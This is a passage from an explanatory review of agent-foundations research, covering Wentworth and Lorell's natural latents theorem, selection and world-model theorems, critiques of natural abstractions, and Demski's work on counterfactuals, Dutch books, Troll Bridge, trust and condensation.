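Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in a paper also called *Natural Latents*, apply this result to two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each has a latent that makes the parts independent, but their latents may be quite different. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural.

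The proof above establishes the "if" half. The "only if" half holds because Bob could use X₁ as his latent. Once X₁ is fixed, it can't vary with X₂. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Bob's latent is the artist's whole picture, it determines the green lines but isn't determined by them.

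The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Let m be the mediation error, which measures, in bits, how far the parts are from being independent given Bob's latent. Let r be the redundancy error, the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing one part. The uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is then at most m + 2r.

In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows whether heads or tails was more common in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Knowing the bias must therefore leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question. The bound soon becomes useless as the error grows, and it guarantees nothing if Alice's latent is a single bit and the redundancy error is half a bit.

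The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about the two parts and divide the world into those parts in the same way. Embedded agents may not make the same predictions, because an agent with no true hypothesis can settle on a false one or keep switching between several.

The same requirement limits how much the theorem helps with ontological crises. Suppose the concept of a table is a natural latent over two parts of the world. A new physics that makes the same predictions about those parts, and fully explains how they depend on each other, must still determine where the tables are. But the theorem no longer applies if the new physics makes different predictions.

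### Selection theorems

The translation theorem doesn't show that any agent will use natural latents. Wentworth hopes that selection theorems will show this, and he proposed a research programme on them in 2021. A selection theorem is a result about which internal structures a selection process, such as evolution or training, will favour. For example, it might concern the form of an agent's goals or whether the agent has a world-model.

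Dutch book arguments come close to being selection theorems. Under certain assumptions, an agent that doesn't act as if it were maximizing expected utility will give up resources for nothing, so one might expect selection to remove it. But Wentworth thinks these assumptions, such as that the agent has no internal state, are too strong to apply to people.

His subagents argument drops that assumption. Suppose an agent consists of two subagents and makes a trade only if neither objects. One strongly prefers tea, the other strongly prefers coffee, and both like money. The agent refuses to swap tea for coffee plus $1, and also refuses to swap coffee for tea plus $1.

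No single utility function fits this behavior. It would have to assign tea at least as much utility as coffee plus $1, and coffee at least as much as tea plus $1, which is impossible if more money is always better. But traders can't exploit the agent, because it never accepts a trade that leaves either subagent worse off. So selection against waste might leave agents that have several utility functions and no common scale for them.

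Nate Soares of MIRI objected in 2023 that such agents miss certain gains. Suppose Alice and Bob are offered a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, then a second deal with the roles reversed. Each vetoes the deal that would lose them $1, although accepting both deals would make each of them $2 richer. Soares pointed out that capable subagents would agree in advance to accept both deals, or would compensate each other. He reported that Wentworth seemed to change his mind as they talked. If Soares is right, selection should favour agents whose parts make such agreements, and these would behave more like agents with a single utility function.

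### Do capable agents need world-models?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can work out a model of the environment from the choices of any sufficiently general agent. For every goal made of up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment must have fixed rules and finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another.

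The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a researcher wants to know the probability P that pressing a switch turns on a light. The researcher tells the agent to press the switch 100 times and either get the light at most 30 times or get it more than 30 times. The agent has to commit itself to one of these at the start, and a competent agent will pick the likelier one. By repeating the question with other thresholds and noting where the agent's choice changes, the researcher can estimate P. The error is at most

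√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, suppose an agent is at least half as successful as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 sub-goals. If P is 1/2, the estimate is off by at most 0.1, or by at most 0.01 with 10,001 sub-goals. But if P is 1/1000, the error with 101 sub-goals can be about six times P, so the agent may know almost nothing about rare accidents.

The result also fails for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, so observing its choices gives no useful bounds on the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original result to agents that see only part of their environment.

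The model that the theorem recovers gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Unless the world is very regular, an embedded agent is too small to store such a model of all of it, so it can't be competent at all of these goals. The theorem shows what someone could infer from an agent's choices, but not how the agent represents what it knows.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires only that an agent do well on average over a set of tasks. Each task is a bet on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. The agent may randomize and may see only part of its environment.

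Suppose an agent watches someone put a key in one of two drawers and shut both. It must then bet on whether opening the left drawer will reveal a key. The chance that it will is 90% if the agent saw the key go into the left drawer and 10% if it saw the key go into the right one. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way, even though the best bet differs. A wrong bet succeeds 10% of the time, while the best bet succeeds 90% of the time. That is a relative loss of 89%, so the agent's average loss over the two cases is at least 44%. An agent that does better than this must remember something about where the key went.

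The tasks require an agent to know only what they test. A bet at even odds shows whether the agent thinks an event is more likely than not, but not how likely. To recover the probability, we have to offer the agent choices between the bet and lotteries with various known odds.

Nayebi also proves that if two agents have almost no regret on the same tasks, and neither remembers more than the tasks require, their memories are the same except for labeling. The proof doesn't assume that the agents agree in their predictions. But it does assume that they face the same tasks, while the natural abstraction hypothesis is about a wide variety of minds, which would presumably have different goals.

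### Criticism of natural abstractions

In March 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Soares published a harsher review. He shared Wentworth's hopes but found the technical results much weaker than Wentworth claimed.

Both reviews objected that the theorems held only in infinite limits. The Telephone Theorem describes what survives after infinitely many steps, but a gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but not to anyone in another galaxy. A related theorem needed infinitely many variables, and Soares asked how it could apply to windows, since there are only finitely many of them. Wentworth agreed and said he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be. The 2025 theorem answers this objection, since it covers as few as two parts and has explicit error bounds.

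Soares also objected that another of Wentworth's theorems assumed that a small summary of the data exists, which was what needed explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap. Wentworth and Lorell now give an exact condition for a natural latent to exist. There must be some quantity that one can compute from each part, and the parts must be independent once its value is fixed. But this result doesn't show how often the world even approximately meets the condition, or whether the summary will be small.

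Chan, Lang and Jenner raised two further problems that the 2025 theorem leaves open. One is that the results depend on how one divides up the world. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions share information. But physicists can also describe the particles by their center of mass and the distance between them, and these may share none. Wentworth replied that physics is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into local patches. His critics doubted this, because the center of mass is also a reasonable choice. The 2025 theorem assumes that both agents use the same division.

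The other problem is that a translation may exist but be impossible to carry out. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The output of such a function can contain all the information in the input and still be useless for finding it. Wentworth agreed, and said he was already working on how minds represent abstractions. The 2025 theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but not that anyone could compute it in a reasonable time.

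Soares guessed that a definition of "natural abstraction" loose enough to include windows would also include a great many other concepts, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which ones it used. Nayebi's results fit this guess fairly well, because different tasks require an agent to remember different things.

### Has anyone tested the hypothesis?

The 2021 plan proposed an experiment for each of the three claims. First, researchers would simulate a realistic system in detail and test whether the information that matters far away fits into a small summary. Second, they would check whether people recognize the summary as one of their own concepts. Third, they would train various learners in a simulated world with known abstractions, then look for those abstractions inside the learners.

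Little of this has happened. Computing the summaries by brute force takes far too long, and a first shortcut using linear approximations didn't work. By March 2023, Wentworth had reported only fairly simple checks on small neural networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. The only numerical example in the 2025 paper is the coin calculation.

More indirect evidence comes from neural networks. Wentworth and Lorell note that these networks seem to represent many human concepts, and that researchers have merged separate networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways. Chan, Lang and Jenner list findings on both sides. Different image networks often learn similar features, but each also has some of its own. In one study, networks with the same design learned different representations of the same algebra problems, even when they were trained on the data in the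 same order.

Even close agreement between networks would be weak evidence for the hypothesis, because many of them learn from similar data. People choose what to photograph, what to centre and what to write in the caption, so the data reflect human concepts. Two networks might agree only because both have picked up these human habits. A better test would give learners different observations of the same simulated world, different tasks and no human labels. If they still developed the same concepts, neither shared data nor shared tasks could explain the agreement.

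## How has Demski tried to explain counterfactuals and world-models since the sequence?

Natural latents concern what an agent's model of the world should contain. Demski's later posts are more often about how the agent should use its model, especially to work out what would follow from an action it will probably not take.

*A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, a post from October 2018, describes an agent playing matching pennies against someone who sees its move first. Whatever the agent picks, it gets 0, and the other choice would have given 1. A CDT agent comes to expect 1/2 from each choice, although it has never received anything. If it could leave the game for a sure 1/4, it would stay and keep losing. An EDT agent expects 0 from playing, so it would leave. Demski concluded that an agent's counterfactual beliefs should not contain systematic errors that experience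 could correct.

### The Dutch book argument

Demski soon turned this complaint into a betting argument. He uses "CDT" to mean any theory that rates actions by counterfactual expectations, whether or not these are based on physical causes. He argues that these expectations must equal the conditional expectations that EDT uses, or else a bookie can take the agent's money.

The first version, in *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), uses a problem called Death in Damascus. The agent can stay in Damascus or run to another city. Death has predicted which it will do and is waiting there. A CDT agent treats the prediction as fixed, ends up equally likely to stay or run, and expects to survive with probability 1/2. The bookie then makes two offers:

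1. While the agent is choosing, it can add a side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if it survives. It expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so it accepts.
2. Once the agent has acted, it takes its action as evidence about the prediction and sees no chance of surviving. The bookie offers it 0.5 now if it promises to pay 3 on survival. It accepts again.

The two payments of 3 cancel out. The agent has paid 1 and received 0.5, so it has lost 0.5 wherever it went. Foreseeing the second offer doesn't help, because the bookie makes that offer whether or not the agent took the first.

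In 2020 Demski revised the argument to cover any action with nonzero probability whose conditional and counterfactual expectations differ. One example is Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box, a possible $10 in the big one and a perfect predictor. Suppose a CDT agent thinks it has a 10% chance of taking only the big box. Its conditional expectation for doing so is $10, but its counterfactual expectation is $1, because it thinks the big box is 90% likely to be empty.

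Before the agent decides, the bookie offers it a ticket for 20 cents. The ticket pays the agent's winnings minus $1 if it takes only the big box. The agent expects a $9 payout in that case, which it gives a 10% chance, so it values the ticket at 90 cents and buys it. As the agent decides, the bookie offers to buy the ticket back for 10 cents. If the agent considers taking both boxes, the ticket is worthless. If it considers taking only the big box, it now uses its counterfactual expectation of winning $1, so it expects the ticket to pay nothing on average. It sells in either case and loses 10 cents.

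The ticket's initial value is the probability of the action times the gap between the two expectations. If the chance of taking only the big box were 1 in 1,000, the ticket would be worth about a cent. If it were zero, the agent would pay nothing, and the argument would fail. This limit is serious because the five-and-ten problem is about actions that an agent can prove it won't take. Demski accepts the limit but thinks realistic agents are mostly unsure what they will do.

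Appel objected that the bets might change the decision. One example is the agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it. A bet that makes turning right attractive gives the agent a reason to do it even when undamaged, so turning right is no longer evidence of damage. Demski replied by proposing bets of about a millionth of a unit, which are too small to affect the choice.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published a related argument in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, and the philosopher Arif Ahmed has another. In Ahmed's game, pressing a button costs $1 if a reliable predictor expected it and earns $1 if not. The agent can then bet that the prediction was right, gaining 50 cents if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. An agent that does both loses 50 cents either way, and Ahmed argues that CDT can recommend this.

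In *A dutch book against CDT?* (2021), Wolfgang Schwarz replies that an agent's beliefs about the prediction should change as it deliberates. If it settles on not pressing, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this, expects to win 50 cents from the bet, and has no reason to change its mind. Schwarz thinks CDT should recommend the best such stable decision, which would avoid the loss. This doesn't obviously help in Damascus, where neither staying nor running is stable because the other city looks safer as soon as the agent settles on one.

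### Troll Bridge

If counterfactual expectations must equal conditional ones, an agent could apparently drop counterfactuals and just use EDT. In *Troll Bridge* (2019), Demski explains why this fails. He credits the results to the researcher Sam Eisenstat.

An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth +10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", a troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10.

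The agent uses EDT and gives probability zero to anything it can refute. EDT can't evaluate an action with probability zero, so the agent also follows a "chicken rule": if it gives an action probability zero, it immediately takes that action. This stops it from proving that it won't take some action, which blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. Here, the agent crosses for a dumb reason if it crosses because of the chicken rule.

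The argument again uses Löb's theorem:

1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose it crosses anyway.
3. Its beliefs respect the proof, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better, so it must have followed the chicken rule.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
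6. The agent can follow this reasoning itself. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove outright that crossing leads to −10, so it stays put.

The agent would still refuse to cross if the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001, although crossing would then be worthwhile unless the chance of an explosion were above 99.99999%. So its refusal isn't caution about a small risk. As far as anyone can see from outside, the agent would be safe if it simply crossed because crossing looked good.

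Experience doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that uses logical induction and sometimes explores at random might cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each time, then find the proof and stop. A simple reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning avoids this problem if it starts out optimistic about crossing.

In an earlier version, the agent acts only on proofs, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent. Not crossing is defensible, because the agent can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. But the agent oddly becomes certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

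A commenter thought this reasoning was sane, since an agent that had proved it was safe to cross would have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied by comparing the agent to a chess player who assumes that only a mad player would make a certain move. That player will expect to play badly after making the move, and so will reject it without looking at its consequences. This criticism seems right, though it leaves open how the agent should reason instead.

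### Counterfactuals as subjective beliefs

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), which he describes as a "brain-dump", Demski compares counterfactuals to probabilities. Probability theory gives a few rules of coherence, such as that the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 1, and leaves the rest of a person's beliefs up to them. A theory of counterfactuals could do the same, without specifying one correct way to suppose that a program had given a different output.

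The first rule is that counterfactuals must agree with what actually happens. If an agent believes that crossing would bring +10, and it crosses, it must get +10 or give up the belief. But this rule alone allows almost any belief about actions the agent doesn't take, including beliefs that the Dutch book argument rules out.

In the opposite view, which Demski calls the inferential theory, an agent treats an action as new information and infers what follows from it. EDT does this with probabilities, and proof-based agents do it with axioms. The inferential theory avoids the Dutch book but fails at Troll Bridge.

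Demski wants counterfactual expectations to match conditional expectations in real situations, without logic forcing them to match inside a hypothetical. Take an agent whose counterfactual expectations are +10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Step 1 of the Troll Bridge argument supposes that the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10. Its conditional expectation for crossing then falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at +10. The agent might therefore have crossed because crossing looked good, so step 3 fails and the agent never gets the proof. Without the proof, its conditional expectation can also be +10, which leaves no difference between the two expectations for a bookie to exploit.

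The troll could instead punish agents whose two expectations differ. Demski regards this as a different problem, because the troll would then punish everyone who doesn't follow EDT, and EDT agents don't cross. A commenter made the stronger objection that a troll could blow up the bridge if the system producing the counterfactuals is inconsistent, whatever that system is, and the same proof might then work inside it. Demski agreed this was a serious concern. His plan depends on keeping the logic of counterfactuals too weak to carry out the proof.

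### Why one-boxing might teach the agent nothing

It is hard to find rules that make the two expectations match. Demski shows this with an agent that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a perfect predictor. The agent mostly believes a physical hypothesis, on which the contents of the big box don't depend on its present choice. A rival logical hypothesis holds that taking only the big box pays $10 and taking both pays $1. These are the expectations when the agent is equally likely to choose either action, and after it has taken only the big box:

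| Hypothesis | Big box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, before the choice | $5 | $6 |
| Logical | $10 | $1 |
| Physical, after taking only the big box | $10 | $11 |

When the agent takes only the big box and finds $10, it concludes that the box was full all along and that taking both would have paid $11. It can never check this. It one-boxes only as an experiment, if at all, and otherwise keeps taking both boxes for $1.

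A learning method based on betting does not necessarily correct the mistake. In Demski's proposal, as in logical induction, the agent's beliefs are market prices. A trader who believes the logical hypothesis can buy a contract on the payoff from the big box at $5 and sell one on the payoff from both boxes at $6. After the agent takes only the big box, the market prices of these contracts are $10 and $11. The trader gains $5 on the first contract and loses $5 on the second, so it makes no profit even though it was right about the money the agent received.

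Because the agent didn't take both boxes, the second contract would be void if it were an ordinary conditional bet, and the trader would keep its profit. But ordinary conditional probabilities also respond to proofs, which brings back Troll Bridge. Demski suggests a new kind of conditional bet that gives refunds but doesn't automatically follow proofs about the agent's actions. He left open whether such bets can work, and whether a cleverer trader could profit without them.

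It is also unclear whether the agent is irrational. Eisenstat once pointed out that the agent might believe the predictor fills the box only when the agent takes the box as an experiment, and no experiment could refute this belief.

Demski said in 2021 that he had not yet constructed a theory that met his requirements. A commenter later outlined a theory meant to pass Troll Bridge and avoid the Dutch book, but had not fully formalized it and had no account of learning. Other readers asked under the post whether anyone had done the mathematics, but got no reply there.

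### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, proposed two alternatives in 2020. One is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, only the reasoning it does while its choice is still open. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski notes that this resembles the subjective theory but also seems to include the inferential one, which he thinks starts from a very different intuition.

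Taylor's other alternative lets the agent's source code depend on its policy. An agent that takes the $5 would reason that if it had taken the $10, it would have been running a different program, which is not a contradiction. But the agent must then be unsure which program it is, while in the five-and-ten problem it can read its own code.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts evidential reasoning directly. Its Bayesian agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so their choices can be evidence about other agents. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical agents each decide whether to cooperate. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A CDT agent defects, but an agent that predicts its own actions expects its twin to act as it does, so it cooperates.

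This is close to Demski's inferential theory, since the agent treats its own action as information. The guarantee that the agent's predictions will become accurate still depends on realizability. The paper uses reflective oracles to ensure realizability, so no computer could run its agents. Troll Bridge might still be a problem for a similar agent if its beliefs also had to be consistent with proofs about its own program.

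### Which decision problems are fair tests?

Arguments about decision theories often depend on whether a problem is fair. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski proposes treating a decision problem as a test that we can run on any decision procedure to see how well the procedure does. He calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs the problem gives the agent match what happens when that procedure makes the choices.

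His example is the Smoking Lesion, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. CDT recommends smoking. But if everyone followed CDT, everyone would smoke, and smoking would no longer be a sign of the lesion. A CDT agent that knows how it decides can't believe that the statistics apply to it, so the problem isn't calibrated for CDT.

One version of calibration allows problems in which a predictor imagines the agent seeing something that never happens, which favors updateless decision theory (UDT). But UDT needs a prior, and these problems don't supply one. Demski considers this a drawback, since it is unclear which mathematical truths the prior should already include. The drawback is greater if the agent's concepts change, because its old prior may not refer to anything in its new model.

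### Beliefs and values without complete worlds

The usual picture of a rational agent starts with a set of complete possible worlds, each too big for an embedded agent to store. The agent gives each world a probability and a utility, and rates an action by its average utility. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski argues against a version of this picture that he calls "reductive utility", while staying close to ordinary expected utility theory.

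The alternative is to value events directly, as in Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework. Suppose an agent values a dry picnic at 8 and a wet one at 2, and thinks a picnic is equally likely to be dry or wet. To be coherent, it must value a picnic at 5. The agent can divide the event further if it needs to, but it never has to describe the universe completely.

This allows goals that no program could evaluate from a complete history. For example, an agent may want someone to press a button at some point. Someone might always press it later, so a program that reads the history day by day can never determine that the goal has failed. But the agent can still have an expectation about whether someone will press the button, and revise it as time passes.

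Radical probabilism, another idea that goes back to Jeffrey, loosens the rule for changing beliefs. A Bayesian changes its mind only by learning that something is true. But people often sleep on a question and wake up with a firmer view, without any new evidence they could name. Demski thinks this can be rational for agents with limited time to think. His main condition is that an agent's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs it expects it might hold later, weighted by their probability. If it now gives a claim 60%, it may expect to end up at 80% or 40% with equal probability, but not at 80% or 60%.

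An agent of this kind doesn't need to foresee every piece of evidence or argument that could change its mind. Logical induction is an example, since its probabilities change as it computes. Demski also likes how it handles non-realizability. It learns every partial pattern that helps with prediction, whereas he describes infra-Bayesian learning as a contest in which only the most useful partial model wins.

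### The exchange with Kosoy

Kosoy questioned several of these points in the comments on the 2021 post. Demski had written that infra-Bayesianism doesn't respect logic in the sense Troll Bridge requires, and she asked for a specific case where this would make an infra-Bayesian agent fail. He had none, and said he wasn't claiming such agents are defective. They might pass Troll Bridge by discarding any hypothesis that does badly there, without showing us the correct reasoning. So a good learning guarantee may be enough for Kosoy's purposes, while Demski also wants to understand how a logical reasoner avoids the mistake.

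They also disagreed about radical probabilism. Kosoy thought her proposal, Turing reinforcement learning, already covered it. In that proposal, the agent can run programs and treat their outputs as observations. Its beliefs about the physical world, viewed alone, seem to change without evidence, but the evidence comes from the programs' outputs. Demski accepted that the changes can be described this way, but he still preferred a theory that defines which changes are rational without specifying the hidden evidence.

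Kosoy's most direct challenge was to the betting arguments. She asked why an agent should care about traders who could exploit it if its environment allows no such trades. Demski agreed that this was a weakness, and defended Dutch books mainly because they have led to principles that are attractive for other reasons. That is a fairly weak defense of the claim that counterfactual and conditional expectations must be equal. However, the matching-pennies example supports the claim without a bookie, since the agent in it loses by playing a game it could leave.

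Demski suspects that a broader theory contains both approaches. He suggests a market with separate buying and selling prices, where the gap between them represents Knightian uncertainty. Kosoy said she would be convinced by a theory that kept all the good properties of infra-Bayesianism and allowed more kinds of goals, but neither of them knew how to build one.

### Trust and concepts

More recently, Demski has studied when one reasoner should rely on another that it can't fully predict, such as its own future self. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport look for tiling theorems, which give conditions under which an agent that can modify itself will preserve some property. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), that paper treats self-modification as a separate kind of action whose effects are known and certain. A second paper from 2025 gives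 every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. This suits an embedded agent better, since a robot can damage its processor just by walking into a pond. Demski considers it an incremental improvement.

For world-models, Demski places most of his hope in condensation, a theory of Eisenstat's that Demski explained in *Condensation* (2025). Like Wentworth's work on natural latents, it is about which latent variables to use in describing the world. Ordinary compression makes a description as short as possible, but may mix everything together, so a reader might have to unpack a whole file about a hundred towns to find the population of one. Condensation also saves space, but it sorts the information so that a typical question needs only a small part of it. *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) calls this local relevance. Facts common to all the towns might go on one page and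 each town's own facts on a separate page, so a question about one town would take two pages at most.

An embedded agent needs something like this because it can't consult its whole world-model for every choice. Demski hopes that a better theory of concepts will also help an agent keep track of ideas such as agency when its picture of the world changes. But he says condensation is not a very good model of cognition, and that much work remains.
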